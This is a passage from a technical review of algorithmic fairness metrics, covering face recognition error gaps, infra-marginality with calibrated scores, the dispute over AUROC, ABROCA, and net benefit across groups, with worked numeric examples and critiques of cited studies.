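| 3.0 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 5.8 |

As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the false positive gap shrinks and the sensitivity gap grows. Above 1, both gaps shrink because the model flags hardly anyone in either group. The ratio of false positive rates keeps growing, which helps to explain the very large ratios in face recognition. Under the normal model, a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations in impostor scores would be enough to produce the fifteenfold ratio of false positive rates between Ghanaian and Polish men. At a threshold where 10% of Polish impostor pairs matched, the same shift would give 29% for Ghanaian pairs, a ratio of only 2.9. These figures are rough, since real scores may not follow a normal distribution so far from the average.

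In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tested FaceNet, a widely used face recognition model, on real photos at a range of thresholds. As the threshold rose, the gap in false positive rates approached zero and the gap in false negative rates approached one. The first trend is unavoidable because a high enough threshold produces no false positives in any group. The second is hard to believe because a gap of one means that the same threshold rejects every genuine pair in one group and accepts every genuine pair in another.

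The photo collection had no demographic labels, so Alsayed divided people by the first letter of their names (A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z), which makes such large differences between groups even less plausible. Elsewhere, the paper describes the false negative gap as low and fairly stable across thresholds, which contradicts the sweep. It also lists an accuracy of 0.90 for the first group, with a false positive rate of 0.05 and a false negative rate of 0.03. Those error rates would require an accuracy between 0.95 and 0.97, and the figures for the other three groups have the same problem.

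Alsayed also proposes a Fairness Disagreement Index, which is 0 when all measures agree about the groups. For each pair of measures, it averages two quantities:

½ × (average difference in rescaled values) + ½ × (average difference in ranks).

The index is the mean of this result over all pairs of measures. For FaceNet it was between 1.10 and 1.14 at the thresholds listed, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement. But the formula counts accuracy and error rates as disagreeing even when they favor the same group, because better performance means higher accuracy but lower error rates. In Alsayed's table of group results, accuracy and both error rates rank the first group best and the last group worst, yet applying the formula to that table gives 0.91. Replacing accuracy with one minus accuracy, which is not part of the described method, reduces the index to 0.02. The index is therefore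 not good evidence that the measures disagreed, and the sweep cannot support conclusions about demographic groups.

NIST's evidence is much stronger because Grother and colleagues calculated false match rates at ten thresholds and found very similar trends between countries at all of them. The gap at 0.00003 therefore did not appear only because that value was chosen, although its exact size could vary.

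An auditor can answer the objection for a given system by reporting the two error rates at the deployed threshold and at others the operator might realistically use. Grother and colleagues put typical targets for the false match rate between 0.000001 and 0.01. A phone maker and the operator of an office building may choose targets at opposite ends of that range, so each needs to examine only the part relevant to its own use. The report should also name the software version, because the same threshold can produce different error rates after an update.

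Showing that a group's false match rate is very low takes a lot of data. If a test finds no false matches in N independent impostor pairs, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 3/N. Showing that the rate is below 0.00001 therefore takes at least 300,000 pairs from that group, and more if the same photos appear in many pairs.

Some police searches have no effective threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50, for an investigator to review. A search for someone who is not in the database therefore always returns false candidates, so the false positive rate is 100% in every group. Grother and colleagues point out that the fairness of such a search depends on how well the investigator judges the candidates, which the algorithm's error rates do not measure.

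## Why an accurate model can have unequal error rates

Even a model whose scores are all correct can make more mistakes for one group than for another. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) therefore argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a gap in error rates is poor evidence of discrimination. They start from the threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of error is. If preventing one violent crime is worth four detentions, a court should detain defendants whose risk of committing one is at least 25%. If that trade-off is the same for everyone, the threshold is too, and people with equal risk get the same decision.

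To check whether a court or hospital applies the same standard to everyone, an auditor has to look at people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. Sensitivity and specificity average over whole groups, including people far above or below the threshold. So they almost always differ between groups with different distributions of risk, even if everyone faces the same correct threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

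### Two groups with correct scores

Suppose a model gives every person's risk exactly, and groups A and B (unrelated to A and B in the first section) have 1,000 people each. In group A, half the people have a risk of 0.1 and half 0.6. In group B, half have a risk of 0.3 and half 0.6. The threshold is 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, positive | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged, negative | 200 | 200 |
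| Not flagged, positive | 50 | 150 |
| Not flagged, negative | 450 | 350 |
| Sensitivity | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Specificity | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Every measure except precision is worse for group B, although the scores are perfectly calibrated and the model flags the same number of people in each group, with the same risk. The whole difference comes from people below the threshold of 0.5, whose risk is 0.3 in group B and 0.1 in the other group. None of them should get a flag at that threshold.

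This objection applies to AUROC as well as to sensitivity. Group B has 450 × 550 = 247,500 positive-negative pairs. The model orders 105,000 of them correctly and ties on 112,500. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (105,000 + 56,250) / 247,500 = 0.65. Group A's AUROC is higher because its two risks, 0.1 and 0.6, are further apart than Group B's 0.3 and 0.6, so fewer of its positives are in the low-risk half. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that AUROC depends on the distribution of risk, but they still consider it a reasonable, if imperfect, summary of predictive performance because it adjusts for differences in prevalence.

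The sensitivity gap also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is at least 2.3 times as bad, the right threshold is 0.3 or lower. At 0.3, the model flags everyone in group B, so sensitivity in that group rises to 1.00 and specificity falls to zero. Group A's results stay the same, so group A now has the lower sensitivity.

Choosing a different common threshold may not close the gap in error rates, even when the groups' AUROCs are equal, as they were for COMPAS. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* simulates two groups with equal AUROCs, calibrated scores, and prevalences of 50% and 30%. The groups' error rates differ across the whole range of thresholds.

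### What equal error rates would cost

To raise group B's sensitivity to 0.86, the model would have to flag 57% of the people with a risk of 0.3. It would find 86 more positives and raise 200 more false alarms. A threshold of 0.5 implies that a missed positive and a false alarm are equally bad, so by that standard the change would leave group B worse off.

In a longer paper with the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) apply the argument to diabetes screening. They estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race in a survey of about 15,000 American adults, in which 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, the false positive rate is 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for white Americans. To screen equal shares of both groups, doctors would need thresholds of about 2.2% for Asian Americans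 and 1% for white Americans. They would then miss some Asian patients with risks above 1.5% and screen some white patients with risks below it. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues also prove that, for almost every set of continuous risk distributions, the policy with the best consequences has unequal false positive rates.

A biased model can look fairer than an accurate one when judged by false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that a model without race underestimates Asian patients' risk, so a nominal threshold of 1.5% is effectively 3% for them and 1% for white patients. A model with somewhat less bias than this one would have had nearly equal false positive rates, and anyone comparing only those rates would have preferred it to the accurate model.

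Corbett-Davies and Goel also trained a model on the COMPAS data to predict arrests for violent crime. In the data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had such an arrest. The model's AUROC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but at a threshold of 25% its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The least harmful way to equalize the false positive rates would be to use thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, which would widen the gap and contradicts its own explanation.) The threshold for white defendants would then be too strict, and Black communities would bear much of the harm from releasing more high-risk Black defendants.

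Making a model worse can also equalize its error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel repeatedly merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave everyone in the merged group its average risk. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUROC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. A reader who compared only the false positive rates would miss this problem, which is visible in the AUROC.

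### Which measures should a correct model equalize?

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the answer depends on how the groups differ. It describes the possibilities with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In some graphs, a person's characteristics cause the outcome, as smoking causes lung disease. In others, the outcome causes the characteristics, as a disease causes symptoms. Group membership does not cause the characteristics or the outcome, but unmeasured factors connect it to them.

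A correct model, in their sense, gives the true probability of the outcome among people with the same predictor values. The table shows which of two conditions such a model is guaranteed to meet under each graph.

| What differs between groups | Group is not a predictor | Group is a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| How common each characteristic is (covariate shift) | Calibration within groups | Calibration within groups |
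| Risk for people with the same characteristics (outcome shift) | Neither | Calibration within groups |
| Prevalence (label shift) | Equalized odds | Calibration within groups |
| How the disease appears in patients (presentation shift) | Neither | Calibration within groups |

Pfohl and colleagues also combine the shifts in pairs and get the same results as for outcome shift. No graph guarantees equal results on every measure.

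Label shift is especially informative because it can produce a pure score shift. In their simulation, a single characteristic x follows N(1,1) among positives and N(−1,1) among negatives in both groups, but prevalence is 50% in one group and 10% in the other. A correct model without group membership gives log-odds of 2x + ln(0.3/0.7), since overall prevalence is 30%. Adding group membership raises everyone's log-odds by 0.85 in the first group and lowers them by 1.35 in the second. From these settings one can calculate the results of both models at a threshold of 0.5:

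| | Without group: 50% prevalence | Without group: 10% prevalence | With group: 50% prevalence | With group: 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Specificity | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The model that doesn't use group membership satisfies equalized odds, but a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of 70% in the first group and 21% in the second. Adding group membership corrects the scores and raises accuracy in both groups, but creates a sensitivity gap of 0.38 between them. AUROC does not reflect the improvement or the gap.

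Pfohl and colleagues tested their predictions by training decision-tree models on 50,000 simulated people for each graph and evaluating them on another 20,000. The results generally matched the theory. Group membership improved the models' predictions except under covariate shift or when the other characteristics already revealed a person's group. Sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions.

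### Checking whether risk explains a gap

To find out why a measure differs, Pfohl and colleagues propose a "controlled evaluation", which compares a group with a reweighted version of the whole population:

T = performance in the group − performance in the reweighted population.

Each person's weight is proportional to P(A = a | V), the probability of belonging to group a given a control variable V. After weighting, the population has the same distribution of V as the group. If T is close to zero, differences in V can explain the gap.

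In the two-group example, suppose V is the score and the group is B. People who score 0.1 get a weight of 0 because none of them belong to B. Those who score 0.3 get a weight of 1, and those who score 0.6 get a weight of ½. The reweighted population has a sensitivity of 0.67, the same as group B's, so T is zero and the distribution of risk explains the whole gap.

The variable to control for when comparing groups depends on the causal graph. Under covariate shift, differences in characteristics explain the gaps between groups. Under label shift, differences in the outcome explain them if the model does not use group membership. Differences in the score explain them whenever a given score means the same risk in every group. Pfohl and colleagues recommend choosing the control based on knowledge of how the data arose and reporting the controlled results alongside the ordinary group comparisons.

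They also tried the method on Californian census data, predicting income above $50,000 for about 950,000 people and enrollment in public health insurance for 730,000. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Without them, the same score corresponded to different probabilities of enrollment for nearly every group, and people's other characteristics generally did not explain the gaps. For income, adding race and ethnicity helped less, and the other characteristics explained more of the gaps.

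Income scores were misleading mainly for a group that combined Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Adding race and ethnicity as a predictor did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group poorly because the group had so few members.

A test that controls for characteristics can also fail to detect a bad model. Under covariate shift, even a very inaccurate model will pass if it doesn't use group membership, because it is equally wrong about similar people in every group. Controlling for the score has a related weakness, since scores can be calibrated and still leave out useful information.

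### When the data leave people out

These checks assume that the data represent the people on whom the model will be used. If a person's chance of being in the data depends only on group membership or characteristics in the model, a correct model that includes group membership still predicts risk correctly for everyone. If that chance depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong, but a given score still means the same risk in each group. If it depends on both outcome and group, the same score can mean different risks in different groups.

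In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data include 80% of negatives from both groups but 50% of positives from one group and 25% from the other. This multiplies the apparent odds of being positive by 0.63 in the first group and 0.31 in the second. A person with a true risk of 50% would then get a score of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second, although the scores would look calibrated to anyone who had only these data.

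Within-group AUROC would not reveal the problem either, because the ranking within each group stays the same. Sensitivity and specificity would still be accurate, since the data contain a random sample of each group's positives and of its negatives. An auditor who saw a sensitivity gap but apparently calibrated scores might wrongly dismiss the gap as infra-marginality.

### Objections to the argument

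"True risk" depends on what the developers measured. If a new test could divide the people in group B with a risk of 0.3 into half with no risk and half with a risk of 0.6, the model would find all 450 of the group's positives instead of 300. It would also raise 100 more false alarms, and its AUROC would rise from 0.65 to 0.73. Poor data therefore harmed group B even though the original scores were calibrated.

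Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank can deliberately discriminate with calibrated scores. The bank estimates risk only from an applicant's ZIP code. If Black and white applicants within each ZIP code default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated for both groups. But by ignoring income and credit history, the bank can reject creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas.

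The recorded outcome may also be wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, and earlier sections showed how it can affect arrest data and X-ray labels. Even accurate outcomes can reflect injustice. If a group has higher mortality because its members get worse care, a model that predicts their deaths correctly will give them higher risk scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel would not call the model unfair for identifying a real difference, but someone still has to decide whether acting on its scores would reduce the injustice or entrench it.

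Another objection is that the model misses 33% of the people in group B who turn out positive, compared with 14% in group A. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain that comparing people with the same outcome reflects horizontal equity, the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect deserve the same treatment. Infra-marginality explains why the miss rates differ, but it does not reduce the harm to the people who are missed.

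Elzayn and Goldin also show how accuracy limits the total difference. For scores that are calibrated over the whole population,

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(B | positive) − P(B | negative)].

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the differences in average score between groups, calculated separately for positives and negatives. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences in actual risk between groups at the same score. In the two-group example, the mean squared error is 0.195, and group B makes up 56% of positives and 46% of negatives, so the right-hand side is 0.020. Miscalibration is zero, so the full 0.020 is imbalance. It comes from the negatives, whose average score is 0.41 in group B and 0.25 in group A.

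The new test would lower the total to 0.018, so better information reduces overall imbalance even when the threshold stays the same. But the specificity gap would grow from 0.06 to 0.24. The total can also be small because differences in opposite directions cancel.

People's judgments about whether an accuracy gap is fair seem to depend on why they think it exists. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer models. Participants preferred equal accuracy across races when separate models for each race performed equally well, or when they had no information about how separate models performed. When the separate models differed, participants often thought it fairer to keep that difference. The paper is inconsistent about how unequal amounts of training data affected these ratings. Tong and colleagues recruited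 partly through a computer science department and data science groups, so many participants probably had technical backgrounds, and the results may not reflect wider opinion.

### A cancer model on which the measures mostly agree

Differences in risk do not always produce large gaps in error rates. *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* (Ganta, Kia and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on 43,274 patients from a New York health system. The model predicts which patients with solid tumors will die within 180 days, and a positive prediction prompts a doctor to consider discussing the patient's goals for care.

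| | Asian | Black | White | Other or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 373 | 1,209 | 2,268 | 936 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Precision | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

AUROC, sensitivity and specificity vary little between groups. F1 varies more, mainly because mortality was 15% among Black patients and 9% among Asian patients. If mortality among Black patients had also been 9%, their F1 would have been about 0.29.

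Ganta and colleagues divided one group's rate by another's for each pair of groups. The equal-opportunity ratios, which compare sensitivity, ranged from 0.96 to 1.02. The clinical leaders responsible for the model had decided in advance to accept ratios from 0.80 to 1.25. The upper limit is 1/0.80, so the order of the groups does not affect whether a pair passes. This range is generous enough that sensitivities of 0.71 and 0.57 would pass, even though the model would miss 29% of deaths in one group and 43% in the other. The perfectly calibrated model for groups A and B would narrowly fail, with a ratio of 0.78.

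All the ratios for sensitivity, false positive rate and share of patients flagged were within this range. When Ganta and colleagues narrowed it to 0.90 to 1.11, sensitivity still passed in every comparison. The false positive rate and the share of patients flagged both failed when Black patients were compared with white patients and with patients of other or unknown race. Black patients had the higher false positive rate in both comparisons. The rate for white patients was 0.87 times the rate for Black patients, and the rate for Black patients was 1.16 times the rate for patients of other or unknown race.

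The evidence for similar sensitivity is fairly strong. The published 95% interval for the ratio of sensitivity between Black and white patients, 0.95 to 0.98, looks too narrow for the number of deaths, but a recalculated interval of about 0.92 to 1.00 is still within the stricter range. Ganta and colleagues consider sensitivity more important here because a false alarm leads only to a conversation, while a miss could deny a patient crucial end-of-life care. But they warn that frequent false alarms for one group could lead doctors to ignore alerts for that group.

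Similar error rates may be a sign of miscalibration here, because mortality differed between the groups, at 15% among Black patients and 10% among white patients. If the same score meant the same risk in both groups, the normal model from earlier sections would predict a sensitivity of about 0.82 and a false positive rate of about 0.43 for Black patients, instead of the observed 0.72 and 0.32. The study's model may therefore give Black patients scores that are too low for their risk, as happens under label shift when a model does not use group membership. The study's three fairness measures do not include calibration, so they could not detect this.

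## The dispute over which measures to report

As the cancer audit shows, the choice of measures limits what an audit can find. Researchers disagree about which ones belong in it.

### The case against choosing tools by AUROC

Government agencies often pick the risk assessment model with the highest AUROC, then set its thresholds. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023), in *The Misuse of AUC*, argue that this order hides a policy decision. Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and AUROC leaves that judgment out. People who later dispute the threshold have to accept the model already chosen.

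The implied judgment can be calculated from the ROC curve. At the threshold that minimizes the total cost of errors, the slope of the curve is

slope = [(1 − π) / π] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where π is prevalence. (The formula in *The Misuse of AUC* swaps the numbers of positives and negatives.) For groups A and B in the first section, with a prevalence of 20% and a shared threshold of 1.0, the slopes are 1.45 and 3.08. That threshold is right for group A if a miss is 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm, but for group B only if it is 1.3 times as bad. The shared threshold therefore treats a missed positive in group B as about half as bad as one in group A, although nobody may have intended this.

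Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use small examples to show that AUROC and accuracy can rank models differently. Each model below scores ten cases, five of them positive (+). The slash marks the threshold, and the model flags every case to its right.

| Model | True outcomes, from lowest to highest score | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | − − − + + / − − + + + | 0.84 | 60% |
| X | + − − − − / + + + + − | 0.64 | 80% |
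| Y | − − − + − / + − + + + | 0.88 | 80% |
| Z | − − − − / + + + + − + | 0.84 | 90% |

Model W orders 21 of the 25 positive-negative pairs correctly and model X only 16, yet X makes half as many classification errors. If these were one model's results for two groups, the model would appear to work better for the first group by AUROC and for the second by accuracy.

The comparison of W and X is weaker than it looks, because W's threshold is badly placed. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues note that moving it one place to the left raises W's accuracy only to 70%. Moving it two places to the left raises accuracy to 80%, the same as X's, with no misses and two false alarms. Moving it two places to the right gives two misses and no false alarms. X has one miss and one false alarm, so W can do at least as well as X whichever error is worse.

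Models Y and Z are a better example because each already uses its most accurate threshold. Z has the lower AUROC but finds every positive with one false alarm. Y is preferable only if a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss.

Agencies have also used AUROC to defend tools against charges of bias. One such tool, PATTERN, scores people in federal prisons on their risk of reoffending. A 2020 US Department of Justice report called it racially neutral because its AUROCs were nearly equal across racial groups. The department later changed PATTERN's thresholds, partly to reduce racial disparities, so nearly equal AUROCs had not been enough to make the tool neutral.

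The developer of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System used AUROC to select its model. Researchers later found that the system predicted individual outcomes accurately but had no effect on graduation rates, and journalists found that its false positive rate was much higher for Black and Latino students than for white students. Selecting the model by AUROC therefore didn't prevent a racial gap. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues don't give the system's AUROC by race, so the case doesn't show that AUROC would have missed the gap.

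They also estimate PATTERN's error rate from its AUROC. About 15% of people in the sample were rearrested for a violent crime, and the AUROC for predicting this was 0.77 to 0.78, which they say corresponds to an average error rate of about 7.5%. Their formula assumes that all misclassifications are equally likely. Under the normal model from earlier sections, no threshold would bring the error rate below about 14%, compared with 15% if nobody were flagged. AUROC may therefore be an even poorer guide to accuracy than they suggest.

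### The defense of AUROC

Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, agree that many of these problems are serious but deny that AUROC causes them. If Wisconsin had selected its model by accuracy or F1, the false alarms could still have fallen mostly on Black and Latino students, and the schools' response could have been just as ineffective. No common performance measure penalizes a model for working better for one group than another. They blame the reliance on any single measure.

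They also object to using accuracy as the standard for judging AUROC. Accuracy has the weaknesses described earlier and ignores how confident the model was, so a disagreement between the two measures does not show that AUROC is at fault. Part of the dispute is about terminology. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues criticize a government report for treating AUROC as accuracy, but a footnote in that report defines "accuracy" as the general strength of predictions, measured by AUROC.

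The best argument for AUROC is that developers often choose a model before anyone has set its thresholds, and they need a single number to rank the candidates. A school or hospital that may later set a separate threshold for each group needs a model that performs well over a range of thresholds. For groups A and B, for example, separate thresholds remove the whole gap in error rates. The argument is weaker where everyone must have the same threshold, as in most face recognition systems. Baker and colleagues suggest partial AUROC for decisions that involve only part of the ROC curve.

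They wrongly claim that accuracy has no closed-form confidence interval and that analysts must estimate one by resampling. For a fixed model and independent test cases, accuracy is a proportion, so the Wilson interval from the section on intensive care applies.

The two sides disagree less than a reader might expect from their papers' titles. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues write that using AUROC for validation is not inherently bad, and Baker and colleagues want auditors to combine it with other measures, including fairness measures. They differ mainly on when to discuss how serious each kind of error is. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues want policymakers and affected people to help judge this before an agency chooses its measures, while Baker and colleagues see a role for AUROC when the seriousness of errors is unknown or several thresholds are possible. Both groups have a stake in the question.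 Three of the five people who wrote *The Misuse of AUC* work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned against PATTERN, and two of their critics helped develop dropout models that schools use on a large scale.

### The area between two ROC curves

Baker and colleagues point to a fairness measure that uses the whole ROC curve. Josh Gardner, Christopher Brooks and Ryan Baker introduced it in 2019 for models that predict how students will do. ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, is

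ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |sensitivity₁(u) − sensitivity₂(u)| du,

where u is the false positive rate and the two sensitivities come from the two groups' ROC curves. It is 0 if the curves are identical. If one curve lies above the other everywhere, ABROCA equals the difference between the AUROCs.

ABROCA adds most to a comparison of AUROCs when the two groups' ROC curves cross. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) points out that equal AUROCs guarantee only that two continuous ROC curves meet at some unknown point. One group's curve can be higher at low false positive rates and lower at high ones, so that the differences cancel in the AUROCs. ABROCA adds up the absolute differences, so they don't cancel.

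The table compares group A with three other groups from earlier sections. Group C is the version with the same AUROC as group A.

| Group compared with A | AUROC gap | ABROCA | Sensitivity gap at a threshold of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: all scores 0.5 lower | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| C: positives more spread out | 0 | 0.058 | 0.06 |
| D: only positives' scores 0.5 lower | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.19 |

ABROCA detects the difference between groups A and C that the AUROC gap misses. But it is zero between groups A and B, because shifting a group's scores leaves its ROC curve unchanged. At the shared threshold, the model misses half the positives in both B and D. ABROCA shows the problem only in group D, where moving the threshold cannot fix it. It also doesn't show which group is worse off.

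Small samples create another difficulty. Two estimated ROC curves will differ by chance even if the true curves are identical, and because ABROCA counts every difference as positive, these chance differences never cancel. Suppose two groups both have group A's true ROC curve, and the test set has 50 positives and 200 negatives from each. The vertical distance between the estimated curves at a false positive rate u then has a variance of about

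2 × [R(1 − R)/50 + r²u(1 − u)/200],

where R is the sensitivity at u and r is the slope of the curve. If the distance is approximately normal, its average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. Averaging over all values of u gives an expected ABROCA of about 0.05, nearly as large as the true value for groups A and C. The AUROC difference would average zero.

The ABROCA expected by chance falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many cases. It also depends on prevalence, because sensitivity is hard to estimate when positives are rare. An ABROCA of 0.05 could therefore be strong evidence of a difference in one audit and noise in another. An auditor who reports ABROCA should also report how large it would be by chance for groups of the same size.

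### Auditing scores when the threshold can change

*Exploring AUC-like metrics to propose threshold-independent fairness evaluation* notes that lenders usually adjust their cutoff as the economy and their own preferences change. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) adds that a cutoff can reflect the lender's appetite for risk, the design of the loan or the demands of regulators. A fairness test at one cutoff therefore evaluates the model and the lending policy together, and its result can change with the cutoff even if the scores stay the same.

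Organizations also often choose a threshold to produce a target number of positive predictions. *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* (2022) points out that it is then hard to ensure the model also meets a fairness target at that threshold. Another reason to examine the scores, according to *Reranking individuals* (2024), is that models designed to be fair can flag an unrealistic share of people or fail to meet the fairness standard they were built for. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* relies mainly on the AUROC gap because thresholds vary.

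These are good reasons to look beyond one threshold, but AUROC is still not sufficient, because groups A and B differ in sensitivity at every shared threshold. Reporting both error rates over a realistic range of thresholds, as is done in face recognition, would show that gap.

AUROC is even less suitable when an organization acts on the score itself. Suppose a lender sets interest rates by predicted risk, and a borrower who defaults repays nothing. Ignoring other costs, the lender breaks even at an interest rate r where (1 + r)(1 − p) = 1 and p is the probability of default, so r = p / (1 − p), the odds of default. At a true risk of 4%, the break-even rate is 4.2%. If the model doubles the predicted odds for everyone in one group, the group's AUROC doesn't change, but a borrower in that group with the same true risk pays 8.3%.

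Checking calibration within each group would reveal this overcharging, and it does not require a decision threshold either. The argument for auditing scores therefore supports calibration at least as much as AUROC. However, lenders usually know whether a loan was repaid only if they granted it. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* notes that developers often train models on accepted applicants and then apply them to everyone. A model that looks calibrated among accepted applicants could still be miscalibrated for the rest, and its AUROC for them is also unknown.

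### What the clinical guidance recommends

Medical statisticians have proposed a short list that combines ranking, calibration and decisions. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* names four essential items:

- AUROC.
- A calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies.
- A measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, over a range of thresholds.
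- A plot of the predicted risks, separately for people with and without the condition.

In their preprint, Van Calster and colleagues call accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and Youden's J inadvisable. They do not consider sensitivity and specificity essential, but say researchers may report them descriptively if they give both. Sensitivity alone is a poor basis for choosing a model, because a model that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 1.

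Critics object to accuracy and F1 because a model can score higher on them with wrong probabilities than with correct ones. For example, recalibrating ADNEX lowered its accuracy from 0.79 to 0.69 and its F1 from 0.82 to 0.76 at the 10% threshold. Net benefit, which accounts for how harmful each kind of error is, rose slightly from 0.443 to 0.444.

### Net benefit for two groups

Net benefit subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting them by how harmful they are:

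net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t),

where N is the number of people and t is the lowest risk that justifies treatment. If t is 10%, the weight is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel one true positive. For ADNEX this gives 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443. Advanced surgery for every woman would have a net benefit of 0.428 and advanced surgery for none would have zero. Using ADNEX is therefore equivalent to finding about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women than operating extensively on everyone, with no extra unnecessary surgery.

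At a score threshold of 1.0, the model produces 138 true positives and 127 false positives per 1,000 people in group A, and 100 true positives and 53 false positives per 1,000 in group B. In the table, these decisions stay fixed and only t varies.

| Lowest risk that justifies treatment | A miss compared with a false alarm | Group A | Group B | Treating everyone in either group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
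| 50% | Equally bad | 0.011 | 0.047 | −0.600 |
| 25% | 3 times as bad | 0.096 | 0.082 | −0.067 |
| 10% | 9 times as bad | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.111 |

Group B does better if the two errors are equally bad, and group A does better if a miss is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. In the first row, group B leads by the same margin as it did on accuracy in the first section, because accuracy equals net benefit at t = 50% plus the share of negatives.

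In the last row, the model is useful for group A but harmful for group B, where treating everyone would be better. Lowering group B's score threshold to 0.5 would give both groups the same net benefit in every row. Neither AUROC nor ABROCA could have shown the harm to group B, since both are identical for A and B.

Net benefit is harder to compare between groups when prevalence differs, because its maximum value is the prevalence. If a group had the same error rates as group A but 10% of its members were positive, its net benefit at t = 25% would be 0.022 instead of 0.096. Dividing by prevalence makes the maximum 1 for every group, but some decision scientists object that prevalence is part of how useful a model is. A more useful check is whether, within each group, the model has a higher net benefit than both treating everyone and treating no one.

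### The 2026 review of fairness measures

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to fairness.

A review of 42 studies, selected from 820 screened records, found 63 distinct fairness measures. Of these, 33 depend on a threshold, only 19 were designed specifically for health care, and only one, net benefit by subgroup, concerns clinical utility.

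Matos and colleagues conclude that the field relies too much on threshold-dependent measures, whose thresholds may have no clinical rationale. The counts are limited evidence of overreliance because they show how many measures researchers have defined, not how often auditors use each one. Auditors could have 33 threshold-dependent measures available and still use AUROC in most audits. The criticism of arbitrary thresholds is better supported, since several of the X-ray studies in earlier sections set thresholds without reference to a clinical decision.

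Their advice on individual measures largely follows the earlier clinical guidance, which is unsurprising because Van Calster worked on both:

| Comparison between groups | Advice from Matos and colleagues |
|---|---|
| AUROC | Recommended for differences in ranking |
| Calibration | Desirable, but use summary numbers with caution and add a plot for each group |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | Can be relevant if reported together |
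| Equalized odds as one combined number | Inadvisable, because it is hard to interpret |
| Accuracy or F1 | Inadvisable |
| Cross-group AUROC | Inadvisable for now, because it lacks clinical validation |
| Net benefit | Particularly relevant, but needs more testing |

This advice does not settle the earlier disagreement about whether unequal error rates are unfair when they result only from differences in risk. An auditor who wants readers to judge for themselves has to report sensitivity and specificity for each group, even though the clinical guidance treats them as optional.

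Matos and colleagues also question whether equal performance across groups is the right goal. A gap between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different consequences from one between 0.70 and 0.60. They prefer to check whether a model reaches a minimum acceptable performance in every group. They also criticize the field for rarely reporting confidence intervals.

### Precision-recall curves and group prevalence

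When positives are rare, some researchers recommend replacing AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), another threshold-free measure. The curve plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold. A model that ranks people at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so the baseline is 0.10 for a group with 10% prevalence and 0.30 for a group with 30% prevalence.

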